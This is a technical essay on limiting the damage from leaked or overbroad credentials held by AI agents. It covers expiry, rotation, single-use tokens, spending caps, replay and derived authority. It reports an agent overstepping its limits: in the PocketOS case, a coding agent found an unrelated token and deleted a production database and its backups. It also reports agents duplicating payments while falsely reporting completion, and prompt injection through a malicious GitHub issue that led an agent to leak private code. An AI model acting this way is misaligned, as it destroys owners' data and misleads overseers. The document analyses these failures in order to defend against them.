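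Verizon's 2025 breach report gives a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). GitGuardian's summary of the report puts the sample size at 141. The median probably covers only leaks that were eventually fixed, which would explain why it is so much shorter than GitGuardian's four years.

### Expiry, revocation and rotation

Revocation can end a credential at any time, but somebody has to notice the leak and act. For a key with no expiry date, the usable window is the delay until revocation minus A.

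That delay can be long even when a leak is detected promptly. In Codatus's test, GitHub spotted each key when the repository became public and reported it to AWS, which restricted the keys between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure. A thief who arrived after 8 minutes had full use of the key for at least 4 hours and 22 minutes. A one-hour token would have expired hours before AWS acted, even if it had leaked as soon as it was issued.

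AWS sometimes contacts owners much sooner. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019) recounts how a participant in a programming workshop put a key on public GitHub. AWS phoned the owner within minutes, but the owner was in a conference talk and didn't answer. Clutch, too, found that thieves were often faster than AWS's alerts.

AWS restricts a leaked key by attaching a quarantine policy, which blocks some harmful actions but doesn't revoke the key. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* cites the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who says that a thief with a quarantined key can still run commands on existing servers and turn off the log of account activity. Quinn based his analysis on the published policy, and nobody has shown such an attack. Truffle found the quarantine policy on 929 of 7,590 working user keys. On 112 of them, it was a version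 that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left those keys active for about three years.

An expiry time makes a stolen credential useless even when nobody knows whose it is and so nobody can revoke it. *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked* (Cardiet, 2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of data that attackers copied from automated build servers in March 2026. The security firm Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of the files to company domains, but many others contained sensitive secrets and nothing to identify the owners, so researchers can't warn them. Any secret in those files that had a one-hour lifetime had expired before Hudson Rock opened the archive.

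Some tokens keep working until they expire even if the issuer revokes them, depending on how the service checks tokens. An issuer can make each token a random string that the service has to look up in the issuer's records on every call. If the issuer deletes the record, the next call fails.

An issuer can instead make the token self-contained by writing the caller's identity, the scope and the expiry time into it and adding a digital signature. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, reads the expiry time, and accepts or rejects the token without contacting the issuer. This is faster, and it keeps working when the issuer is offline. But cancelling a token has no effect on this check, so a stolen copy keeps working until it expires.

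Suppose an agent has a self-contained access token that lasts an hour, and five minutes after it is issued the agent's owner notices it has been stolen. The owner can cancel the refresh token, but the stolen access token will still work for another 55 minutes. The owner may therefore have to wait up to the token's full lifetime for a cancellation to take effect, which could be most of a day with a 24-hour token.

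Designers can make services reject a stolen token before it expires, but only by giving up some convenience. Services can check every call against a list of cancelled tokens or ask the issuer about each token, which brings back the lookup. The issuer can also replace its signing key. Once services stop trusting the old key, they reject the stolen token and every other token signed with that key.

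A service can also check the caller's current permissions on every call, regardless of what the token permits. The temporary credentials in hrbrmstr's test were genuine and had not expired, but AWS refused them because a rule attached to their role denied everything. An owner could add such a rule in an emergency, but it would block everyone using the role, including the legitimate agent.

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one, and people are often better at issuing than cancelling. In August 2026, an organisation named in the archive that Cardiet describes told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had rotated everything. Its disclosure policy allowed outsiders to test credentials, so Beaumont tried the old ones, and they still worked. Beaumont hasn't named the organisation, and Cardiet treats the story as a single data point.

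Better evidence comes from an attack on Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from the project's automated build system. Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, rotated its credentials on 1 March and later admitted that it had missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

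Mondoo's vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reports that Aqua took a few days to rotate its credentials and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. An attacker with one working token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them.

Short lifetimes would have dealt with the credentials that Aqua forgot, because those would have expired on their own. Expiry would have helped less against an attacker who could copy each new secret as it appeared, and Aqua had to cancel all its credentials at once to stop that.

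Expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. If a token lasts an hour, some system has to issue a new one every hour, and an agent partway through a long task stops if the replacement doesn't arrive.

### When rotation gives a false sense of security

Clutch Security (2024), which sells tools for managing such credentials, argued from its leak tests that rotating secrets every 30, 90 or 120 days gives companies a false sense of security, because thieves use a leaked secret long before the next rotation. The usable-window formula can be used to check this argument if each rotation cancels the old secret. The table compares a thief who needs 8 minutes with one who takes 95 days, the median delay before ransomware in Verizon's report.

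| Time between rotations | Chance the secret still works after 8 minutes | Expected window | Chance the secret still works after 95 days | Expected window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 23 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 30 days | almost 100% | 15 days | 0% | 0 |
| 90 days | almost 100% | 45 days | 0% | 0 |
| 120 days | almost 100% | 60 days | 21% | 2.6 days |
| 1 year | almost 100% | 182.5 days | 74% | 100 days |

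Clutch's criticism of all three rotation intervals holds for fast thieves. Rotating every 30 days instead of every 120 cuts the time a leaked key is expected to keep working from 60 days to 15, but a program that finds a key in 8 minutes can use it well before then. Monthly rotation therefore doesn't make a leaked key harmless.

The argument is weaker against slow attackers. A 30- or 90-day rotation schedule stops an attacker who arrives after 95 days. But 95 days is a median, so half of those attacks came sooner, and a 90-day schedule would stop only some of them. Many of the leaked keys in the Truffle and GitGuardian studies had lasted for years, and monthly rotation would have disabled nearly all of them. That is a large improvement, even though it wouldn't have stopped the first thief.

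Rotation rarely prevents an automated thief's first use of a stolen credential unless the interval is very short. If the thief needs 8 minutes to use the credential, half of all thefts fail when its lifetime is 16 minutes, and all of them fail when it is 8. The thieves in the CyberDesserts test took 30 to 105 seconds, so stopping half of their thefts would require a lifetime of 1 to 3.5 minutes. For a thief who needs ten seconds, the lifetime would have to be 20 seconds, and an agent can spend longer than that waiting for one reply from its model.

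Clutch also reported that when it rotated secrets every hour and leaked each new one, thieves compromised them at the same rate as before. The formula predicts this result, because every secret leaked at the start of its life and the thieves needed only minutes. Clutch took it as proof that even aggressive rotation fails, but the test shows only that rotation can't fix a leak that stays open. It didn't cover a single leak, after which the next rotation would have locked the thief out within the hour.

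Clutch recommends replacing rotated secrets with "ephemeral identities", which are also short-lived. If a program published these credentials as soon as it received them, thieves would presumably use them just as quickly. Ephemeral credentials are safer mainly because a program can fetch one when it starts and keep it in memory, so a developer has no reason to paste it into a file that might later become public.

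## Limiting how often a credential can be used

A program that makes ten calls a second can make 36,000 before a one-hour token expires. An owner can guard against this with a use limit, which caps the calls, spending or actions that one credential allows. A single-use credential has a cap of one. Cryptographers also put data limits on keys, but mostly for different reasons.

### What volume means for a token

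Using a random API key many times doesn't make it easier to guess. An AES key, by contrast, needs a data limit because every block gives an attacker a little more evidence. Hardt and colleagues require issuers to keep an attacker's chance of guessing a token at or below 2^-128, and recommend 2^-160. At 2^-128 per guess, someone making a billion guesses a second for a year has about one chance in 10^22 of finding a particular key, however many times its owner has used it.

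The number of uses matters because a bearer secret travels with every call. Each time, a copy passes through the agent's program, perhaps a company's proxy server, and then the service's own machines, and any of these may write it to a log or an error report. Suppose each call has a small probability p of leaving a copy where a thief can read it. The chance that none of n calls does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

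1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 10,000, this is about 9.5%. An agent that makes 300 calls per task reaches 10,000 calls in 34 tasks.

| Calls made with the same key | Chance that at least one leaks a copy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

The value of p is an illustration, and real leaks are less evenly spread. A program that prints its token to a log usually does so on every call, including the first. The debugging output that Chen and colleagues found in many skills leaks tokens this way. The formula better fits rare accidents, such as an error report that happens to include a whole web request.

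Splitting work among many tokens doesn't reduce the number of leaks, although splitting data among many AES keys does reduce an attacker's total advantage. An agent that uses a fresh token for each of its 10,000 calls still sends 10,000 secrets, and the chance that at least one leaks is still 9.5%.

If the service accepts each token only once, a copy found in a log after the agent's call is useless. Suppose one leaked copy in a hundred reaches a thief before the agent has used the token. The chance of a usable leak over 10,000 calls is then about 0.1%, and the thief can make only one call with the stolen token.

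If the agent gets each of those 10,000 tokens by sending the issuer the same reusable secret, that secret is sent 10,000 times, and the 9.5% applies to it instead.

### How a service enforces a single use

A token doesn't change when it is used, so a service must keep a record to enforce single use. Each token contains a unique identifier. When a call arrives, the service checks whether the identifier is in its list of used ones. If so, it refuses the call; otherwise, it adds the identifier to the list and carries out the action.

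The look-up and the addition have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can get in between them. Otherwise, if two copies of a token reach two servers a millisecond apart, both servers can check the list, fail to find the identifier, and act. The usual solution is a database table that cannot hold the same identifier twice. Both servers try to insert the identifier, and only the one that succeeds may continue.

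A service that enforces single use can delete a used identifier from its list once the token has expired, so shorter lifetimes keep the list smaller. At 1,000 calls a second, the list would hold 3.6 million identifiers if tokens last an hour and 300,000 if they last five minutes.

Sharing the list of used tokens adds overhead that is hard to avoid. Even if the tokens are self-contained, every server that might receive one has to check the same list to enforce single use.

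OAuth's designers have argued about whether strictly enforcing single use is worth the effort. When a user approves a program's access, the issuer sends an authorization code through the user's browser, and the program exchanges it for an access token. OAuth has long required programs to use each code only once. But some designers wanted codes to be self-contained, and a commenter in *OIDCC appears to override single-use nature of auth code in RFC6749* notes that strict enforcement can then be "prohibitively difficult", and that it is hard even with ordinary codes in a large distributed system.

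In 2021, OAuth's working group discussed dropping the requirement that issuers enforce single use of authorization codes. A program already had to prove, with a second secret, that it had started the exchange, and supporters of the change thought this gave all the protection that single use did. Narayanan (2021) agreed in *Authorization code reuse and OAuth 2.1*, having seen legitimate programs present a code twice because a connection failed or a user refreshed the page. Pieter Kasselman of Microsoft replied in the same thread that an attacker might find both the code and the second secret in a log. I think Kasselman's argument is stronger for agents, whose logs tend to record everything. The current draft by Hardt and colleagues largely keeps the requirement. It requires issuers to return an access token only once for each code, and recommends that codes last no more than 10 minutes.

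### What a single-use token leaves open

An attacker can still steal a single-use authorization code and use it before the real program does. Hardt and colleagues explain that the attacker then gets the access token and the program gets nothing. When the program tries the code, the issuer receives it a second time and can tell that something is wrong. The issuer must refuse the second attempt and should revoke any tokens it gave out for that code, including the thief's. If it does, the thief has the token only for the time between the two attempts.

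When a code is sent in a second time, the issuer should cancel the tokens already issued for it only if the second request is valid in every other respect. Otherwise anyone who found an old code in a log could send it in and cancel the real program's tokens.

Refresh tokens can similarly reveal a leak. Guidance from the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which publishes the OAuth standards, describes how an issuer can return a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. If a thief and an agent both hold the same refresh token, whichever uses it second presents a cancelled one. The issuer can't tell which of them is the thief, so it revokes the current refresh token too, and the user has to approve the agent's access again.

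This works only if both the agent and the thief keep using the token. If the agent finishes its work and never refreshes again, there is no second attempt to detect, and the thief can carry on. The check can also produce false alarms. If an agent sends a refresh request and loses the reply, it still has only the old token, and the issuer can't distinguish its retry from a theft. An agent working overnight would then be stuck until someone logged in.

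Even a credential limited to one call can do serious damage, because that call could delete a database or export a customer list. One "use" may also include more than one call. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes temporary credentials for the Gemini Live API, a service for live conversations with Google's models. An app on a user's phone connects to this service directly, and the user could extract any API key stored in the app, so the developer's server keeps the key and uses it to get a temporary token for the app. By default, the app can use the token once, has one minute to start, and can send messages for 30 minutes.

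One use here means one session. A thief who starts a session before the app does can talk to the model at the developer's expense for the rest of the 30 minutes. According to Google's *Live API* reference, developers can extend the 30 minutes to just under 20 hours, or remove the limit on uses by setting it to zero. They can also lock the token to a particular model and settings, which stops a thief from using it with others. The reference lists no field for a spending limit.

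Tight limits can also break legitimate programs. An app using Google's Live API has to reconnect every 10 minutes, and Google's documentation says this doesn't count as another use. In *Ephemeral token resumption consumes uses even with uses=1 (Live API v1alpha)* (2026), a developer reports that the service refused to reconnect because a single-use token had "been used too many times". Google's staff passed the report to their engineers. Meanwhile, the developer raised the limit to five, which leaves spare uses for a thief who copies the token while it can still start a session.

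### Caps on calls and on spending

Capping a credential at more than one use requires a counter instead of a list of spent identifiers. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses such counters to limit how often one agent can contact another. Each agent's owner writes a contact policy, and a central service called the Provider enforces it. In the paper's example, the policy allows 15 one-time keys to a calendar agent belonging to Alice and 10 to each of the other calendar agents at her company.

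To contact another agent, Alice's agent asks the Provider for a one-time key, and the Provider reduces her agent's count by one. The two agents use the key in a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The receiving agent then issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. When the token expires or the requests run out, Alice's agent has to ask the Provider for another key. The Provider hands out only one key at a time, so an attacker who takes over an agent doesn't find a stock of unused keys.

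The two caps multiply, so if each token allows 10 requests, an attacker who controls Alice's agent can send at most 10 with its current token and at most 150 with all 15 keys, unless the receiving agent's owner grants more. That owner may notice and block her agent well before the attacker reaches 150.

A smaller quota means more trips to the Provider. An agent making m requests with a quota of Q needs m/Q trips, rounded up, so 100 requests need 100 trips with a quota of one and 10 with a quota of 10. Syros and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.165 seconds on each of three tasks with a quota of 10. The tasks took between 28 seconds and six minutes, and the agents spent most of that time waiting for their models. If each trip takes 0.165 seconds, a quota of one would add only 16.5 seconds to a task with 100 requests. Many owners could tolerate a much lower quota than they might expect.

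SAGA counts every request equally, though, whether it is for a free slot on Tuesday or a copy of every email. When calls cost money, an owner can cap spending instead. A spending cap suits model providers, because the price of a call depends on how much text the model reads and writes.

Enforcing a spending cap is a little harder than counting calls, because a call's price isn't known until the model has finished. Suppose a key has a cap of $50 and has used $49 of it when 20 calls arrive at once, each costing up to $2. If the service only checks that the amount already spent is below $50, it accepts all 20, and the bill can reach $89. To prevent this, the service can set aside the maximum price before each call and return any unused amount to the balance afterward. It would then refuse all 20 calls, because each needs $2 set aside and $1 is left.

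Many owners would barely notice a spending cap. The typical account in Truffle Security's study spent only three cents in July, so a cap of $10 a month would not have interrupted its owner and would have stopped a thief from spending more than that. Yet owners often don't set one, and a key that leaked from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had no spending limit. A spending cap doesn't protect data, because copying a company's customer list may cost a thief less than a cent.

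Some services limit the rate of calls instead of the total number. This protects the service from overload, but the number of calls a thief can make still depends on the token's lifetime. At 60 calls a minute, a thief who takes 8 minutes to start using a stolen one-hour token has about 23 minutes of use on average, enough for nearly 1,400 calls. A cap of 100 calls would stop the thief in under two minutes.

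### When every retry gets a fresh token

All of these limits apply to a particular token, and an agent can usually ask for another. Suppose a user confirms a transfer of $500, and the issuer gives the agent a single-use token for it. The bank accepts the token and moves the money, but its reply gets lost. The agent doesn't know whether the transfer went through, so it asks the issuer for another token. The issuer has marked the first token as spent, but it treats this as a new request and issues a second one. The bank has never seen the second token, so it moves another $500. The user confirmed one transfer and the bank made two, although the agent used each token only once.

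Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay, because the agent repeats the meaning of a request without reusing a token. To measure how often this happens, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages. They tested each action with four unclear outcomes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

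| What happened after the agent's request | Runs in which the agent asked again |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |

The rate varied only from 36% to 44% across model families. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers refused every attempt to reuse an old token, but it issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests.

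These rates cover only runs in which something had already gone wrong, so they don't mean that agents repeat 40% of their actions. More capable models may also repeat actions less often. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests in which simulated services failed in various ways. After a lost acknowledgement, the most capable models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, and weaker models in 18%. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once, and they could often check whether an action had happened, which probably explains much of the difference from the 58% that Xu and colleagues found.

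Checking whether a transfer went through doesn't always prevent a duplicate. A request can time out while it is still on its way. The agent checks the account, finds no transfer and sends another request, and then both arrive. Here, the most capable models Li tested made a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, they did so in 74%. Li proves that checking cannot rule out duplicates unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take to arrive. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

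An attacker can make an agent repeat a request even when the network hasn't failed. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who does this by controlling some of the text the agent reads. If the issuer grants a new single-use token for each request, 20 requests turn one confirmed $500 transfer into $10,000 of transfers.

### Counting the approval instead of the token

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's approval. When the user confirms the transfer, the issuer writes a record that survives a crash. The record contains a description of the action (the user, the operation, its full details and the target account), an identifier for the user's confirmation, and a budget, which here is one.

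The database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. When the agent asks for the same transfer again, the issuer finds the existing record and returns it with whatever budget remains. To send $500 twice, the user confirms twice or approves a budget of two.

The budget then moves through three states:

1. *Issued*: the agent may carry out the transfer but has not started.
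2. *Prepared*: the agent's program has claimed the budget and is about to call the bank. This change is atomic, so if eight copies of the agent try to claim the budget at once, only one succeeds.
3. *Committed*: the bank has returned a receipt, and the program has checked it.

At the second step, the program also computes an idempotency key from the record's identifier, the position in the budget and the name of the tool, and sends it to the bank with the transfer. The key isn't a secret or a credential. If the bank receives the same key again, it treats the request as a repeat, returns the original result and moves no money.

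If the bank's reply gets lost as before, the record is still marked *Prepared*. When the agent asks again, the program finds the record and repeats the call with the same key. The bank sends back the old receipt if it has already moved the money and moves the money now if it hasn't, so the user pays $500 either way.

The same record covers agents that pass work to each other, since an agent that delegates the transfer has to hand over part of its budget. It also determines whether the user withdrew an approval in time.

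*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) handles uncertainty more cautiously. Its broker is a program that changes cloud settings for an agent when the agent presents a signed, single-use certificate. The broker marks the certificate as used before it acts. If it then crashes and can't prove that nothing happened, the certificate stays used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. Nobody can replay the old certificate, but the agent could repeat the change with a new one unless its approver notices that the change has already happened.

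Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several existing defences on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an agent should be allowed to take an action at all. SUDP ties a single-use grant to one exact operation. The table shows how often each kind of failure got through.

| System | Unauthorised first action | Fresh token for a repeated request | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
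| Progent | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease's record without a permission check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other systems weren't built to stop repeated requests, so their failures in the middle column are unsurprising. The fifth row is more informative because it shows that a record of approvals doesn't stop a bad action that somebody has approved, and the action can be repeated as many times as the budget allows.

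CapLease also worked when Xu and colleagues killed and restarted its processes in 12,000 different patterns, and with budgets of 2, 5 and 10. It added an average of 0.92 milliseconds to each action. A version that kept the whole record on a server and gave the agent only a reference to it worked equally well, so the protection comes from the record and not from the format of the token.

A stolen CapLease authorization is of little use to a thief. It permits one exact transfer, already approved by the user, to one account, and the record names the agent that may carry it out.

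### What the record depends on

CapLease can limit how many times the agent's program starts an action, but only the receiving service can guarantee that the action happens once. If the bank ignores the key, a program that crashes after the transfer but before the receipt may pay twice when it recovers. Xu and colleagues tested a service without this guarantee and got duplicates.

Services that accept such keys for only some actions are therefore a weak point. In Li's simulation, which imitates common real services, the billing service accepted them for charges, but the email, ticket and deployment services didn't accept them. When Li changed the services to accept keys for every action, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of their first attempt or changed it when they retried, which suggests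 that the surrounding program should choose the key, as CapLease's does.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. A retry that falls into the next interval would get a new key, so the service would repeat the action. If the user wanted two identical payments and both fell in the same interval, the service would make only one. CapLease avoids both problems by computing the key from the approval record, which doesn't depend on the clock.

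CapLease must also recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that CapLease treated as new actions from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the system never treated two calls with different effects as equivalent. Somebody has to write those rules for every tool, and CapLease refuses a request it can't classify.

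An agent that doesn't know why its request was refused may give up. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely finished 9 when they got a refusal with no explanation, 37 when they got a structured explanation, and 55 when they also used the explanation to plan again.

Xu and colleagues assume that several parts of the system are honest and correct. Nobody may restore the database to an earlier state, since that would bring back spent budgets. If the user's app shows the same confirmation twice, it must give both the same identifier, or one decision becomes two approvals. The tool descriptions must also be correct. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled actions with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. Treating outside text as if it came from the user led to 9,020 unsafe actions.

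## Why authority does not behave like data volume

CapLease limits a thief to one exact action, fixed in advance. Most tokens permit a range of actions, sometimes including creating other credentials, so limiting a token's lifetime and number of calls may not contain the damage.

Hourly session keys limit a thief to one of the 8,760 hours in a year only if four conditions hold: one key doesn't reveal another, owners erase old keys, the loss is proportional to the data encrypted, and the thief can only read data. If access tokens met all four, a company that replaced a one-year API key with hourly tokens would cut the loss from one theft to about 1/8,760 of its former size.

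### Testing the four conditions on tokens

A thief can often use a stolen token to request another, even though tokens, like random session keys, can't be computed from one another. In AWS, for instance, a temporary credential with permission to create access keys can create one that has no expiry date.

Each hourly token carries the agent's full scope, so a thief with any one of a year's 8,760 tokens can do everything the agent can do until that token expires. The loss therefore isn't proportional to time either, whereas a leaked hourly encryption key exposes only that hour's traffic.

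The thief can also act, because the purpose of a token is to make a service do something.

An expired token no longer grants access, so nobody has to find and destroy a copy left in a forgotten backup, as they would with an old session key. But expiry only stops further calls. It doesn't restore deleted files or return transferred money, and the thief keeps any data obtained with the token.

### What a stolen credential reaches

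A thief may be able to do more with a stolen token than its written scope covers, because one credential can lead to another. The thief's full reach is a mathematical closure, found by starting with a set, adding whatever its members lead to, and repeating until nothing new appears.

Let P(c) be the set of actions that a credential c permits. The thief begins with

R₀ = P(c)

and at each step adds the actions of every credential that the current set can produce:

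Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ P(d), for every credential d that some action in Rₙ can create or capture

"Capture" includes actions such as reading a password in a file or opening a reset link in a mailbox. The process must stop because the number of actions is finite. The actions in the final set that are not in P(c) are derived authority, the authority gained by using one credential to create or capture others.

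The thief has to obtain each new credential while the one before it still works, but doesn't need the old one afterwards. Access therefore ends when the last useful credential in the closure stops working, which can be long after the stolen one has expired.

Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud accounts with a five-minute token that can only create access keys, but can create them for any user. A thief who copies the token can create a key for an administrator with one call. R₀ contains one kind of action, but R₁ contains everything the administrator can do. A thief who needs one minute to act succeeds 80% of the time and, by the formula for the usable window, has 1.6 minutes of access with the token on average. But the new key lasts until someone revokes it. If the owner finds it after 30 days, the expected window is 0.8 × 30 = 24 days, about 21,600 times longer than the token's.

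Suppose another agent has a token that lasts a year but can only read one folder of marketing drafts. If the folder holds no credentials, R₁ is the same as R₀ and the closure is complete. The thief can read the drafts for half a year on average, but will probably copy them all in the first few minutes. After that, the thief gains only new drafts.

| Stolen credential | What it permits | What the thief can reach | When access ends |
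|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | Creating access keys | Everything an administrator can do | When someone revokes the new key |
| One-year token | Reading one folder without credentials in it | That folder | Within a year |
| One-year token | Reading one folder that contains a database password | That folder and the database | When someone changes the password |

The third row shows that a token's scope alone doesn't determine how much damage a leak can do. The token has the same permissions as in the second row, but a colleague who saves a settings file in the wrong place extends its reach. The comparison also depends on what the folder contains. If it held medical records, leaking the year-long token might be worse, because reading them once is enough to cause harm.

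Who can create which credentials matters most in larger systems too. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) models how a break-in spreads between connected services. In its model, the spread depends on which identities each service can create or derive.

An issuer can keep the closure small by refusing to create a credential that is stronger or longer-lived than the one presented. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, applies this rule when one agent starts another. The new agent gets a strict subset of its parent's permissions and a credential that can't outlast the parent's. Under that rule, a key created with the five-minute token would have expired within the same five minutes. The rule doesn't cover the password in the folder, because a thief can read a file without going through an issuer.

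### Damage over time and damage in one call

Some losses grow for as long as the thief has access. Someone who runs AI models on another person's account costs the owner more every minute. Other losses come all at once, such as a payment to the thief's account. Let r be the loss per minute of access and F the loss that the first call can cause. With a lifetime L and a thief who needs a time A to act, the expected loss is

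(1 − A/L) × F + r × (L − A)²/(2L)

The first term is the chance that the token still works, multiplied by the one-off loss. The second is the expected usable window multiplied by the loss per minute.

Suppose the thief needs one minute, can use $1 of paid services a minute, and can also send one payment of $5,000. The table is for a token that leaks once, at a random moment in its lifetime, without anyone noticing.

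| Lifetime | Expected loss from paid usage | Expected loss from the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1.60 | $4,000 |
| 15 minutes | $6.53 | $4,667 |
| 1 hour | $29 | $4,917 |
| 1 year | about $262,800 | about $5,000 |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from a year to five minutes divides the loss from usage by about 164,000 but reduces the loss from the payment by only 20%. Forbidding payments, or requiring separate approval for each one, would remove the payment loss at any lifetime.

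Whether a token's expiry can interrupt the copying of data depends on how much data there is. At one gigabit a second, a 500-gigabyte database takes about 67 minutes to copy, so a one-hour token would expire before the copy finished, which would stop the transfer if the service checks the token throughout. A 50-megabyte customer list takes less than half a second.

A thief can also cause a loss with a single call by creating a new administrator. The call itself does no immediate harm, but it gives the thief a credential with its own lifetime, so the r term applies again with a much larger L.

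A single call can do serious damage even when no thief is involved. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in a test copy of its system. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent hit a credential error, searched unrelated files and found a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It then used the token to delete the production database and the backups stored with it in one call. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, he had created the token to add and remove web domains and hadn't known that it had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole programming interface.

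The agent's task required no power to delete anything in production, but the closure included that power because the agent could read files, one file held a token, and the token could delete the database. A shorter lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. If the token had been fresh, even a five-minute lifetime would have been about 33 times as long as the deletion took.

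The damage also depended on what could be undone. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data, and that owners can now restore a deleted volume for 48 hours. With a delay like that, the loss from a single call again grows with time, because the owner has two days to notice the deletion and reverse it.

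Nobody can add such a delay to a leaked secret. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a budget that restricts how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, but concede that this "limits exposure rather than harm". They would forbid irreversible actions outright or ask for approval every time.

### How authority builds up around an agent

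Agents tend to collect more authority than any one task needs, often starting with a single token that covers many tools. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that accesses GitHub with a classic personal access token. If the token has the broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. For a user with 50 repositories, the task therefore needs 2 of the roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository that the token allows.

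A fine-grained token could permit just those two. But the next task, fixing a failing build, requires permission to change code, and the one after that concerns another repository. An owner who adds permissions as needed and never removes any ends up with a token that permits everything any past task required. Asking the user each time doesn't reliably prevent this, since Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

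The added permissions can be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that reads public issues may read a stranger's instructions. If it can also read private code and open pull requests (proposed changes) in a public repository, those instructions could lead it to publish the code. Each permission has a good reason, but the owner never decided to grant all three at once. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious issue in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

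Delegation spreads authority further. A lead agent may split a job among several sub-agents, and the easiest way to equip them is to give each one a copy of its own token. With five sub-agents, the token can leak from five more places, and an attacker who plants an instruction in any one of them can use the token's full scope. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found that existing systems do little to limit the combined effect of a series of individually permitted actions.

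Passing on less authority at each step prevents part of this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) scores every resource between 0 and 1 by how much damage its misuse could cause. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is within its scope and the score fits within its remaining budget. Suppose a lead agent has used 0.4 of its budget of 1, so it can still reach a production database that scores 0.6. It starts a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.8. The 0.4 already used also counts against the sub-agent, leaving it 0.4, so it can reach a test database that scores 0.3 but not the production database.

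Reach never grows along a chain of agents if every sub-agent's scope lies inside its parent's and its budget is no larger, because any resource that passes both tests for the sub-agent also passes them for the parent. If one agent in the chain can create a credential broader than its own, or finds one in a file, the scope condition fails and the chain no longer limits reach.

### Issuing authority for one task

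The usual remedy, task-scoped issue, is to create a token for each task that carries only the permissions the task needs and expires when the task should be finished. GitHub supports a version of this for registered programs, which can get one-hour tokens restricted to named repositories and permissions.

The issuer has to know in advance what access the task needs, but an agent often finds this out only as it works. If the token is too narrow, the agent stops or asks for more access, and users who approve 93% of requests will probably approve that one.

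Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with few permissions and receive others temporarily. Its owner sets the maximum it may ever hold, and the issuer grants each extra permission for a limited time, such as an hour to read or 20 minutes to write. Each grant draws on a budget that refills slowly. Reading uses 1 unit a minute, writing 3 and administering 9. Untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out are dangerous in combination, so these rates are multiplied by 1.5 if the agent has one of the three and by 3 if it has two. The issuer refuses the third, however much budget remains.

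In their example, an agent fixing a build reads the code for 6 minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then borrows write access as well, for another 6 minutes at 14 units a minute, and returns both. The job uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent request temporary access to one private repository after another. It gets access to eight before the budget stops it, and the issuer refuses the public pull request that would have leaked their contents. The issuer keeps refusing after access to the eight repositories has ended, because the model has already read the code and revoking a permission doesn't remove the code from the conversation. The amounts that permissions use from the budget are illustrative,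 and the numbers come from a short simulation rather than a test with real agents.

### When an agent picks the stronger tool

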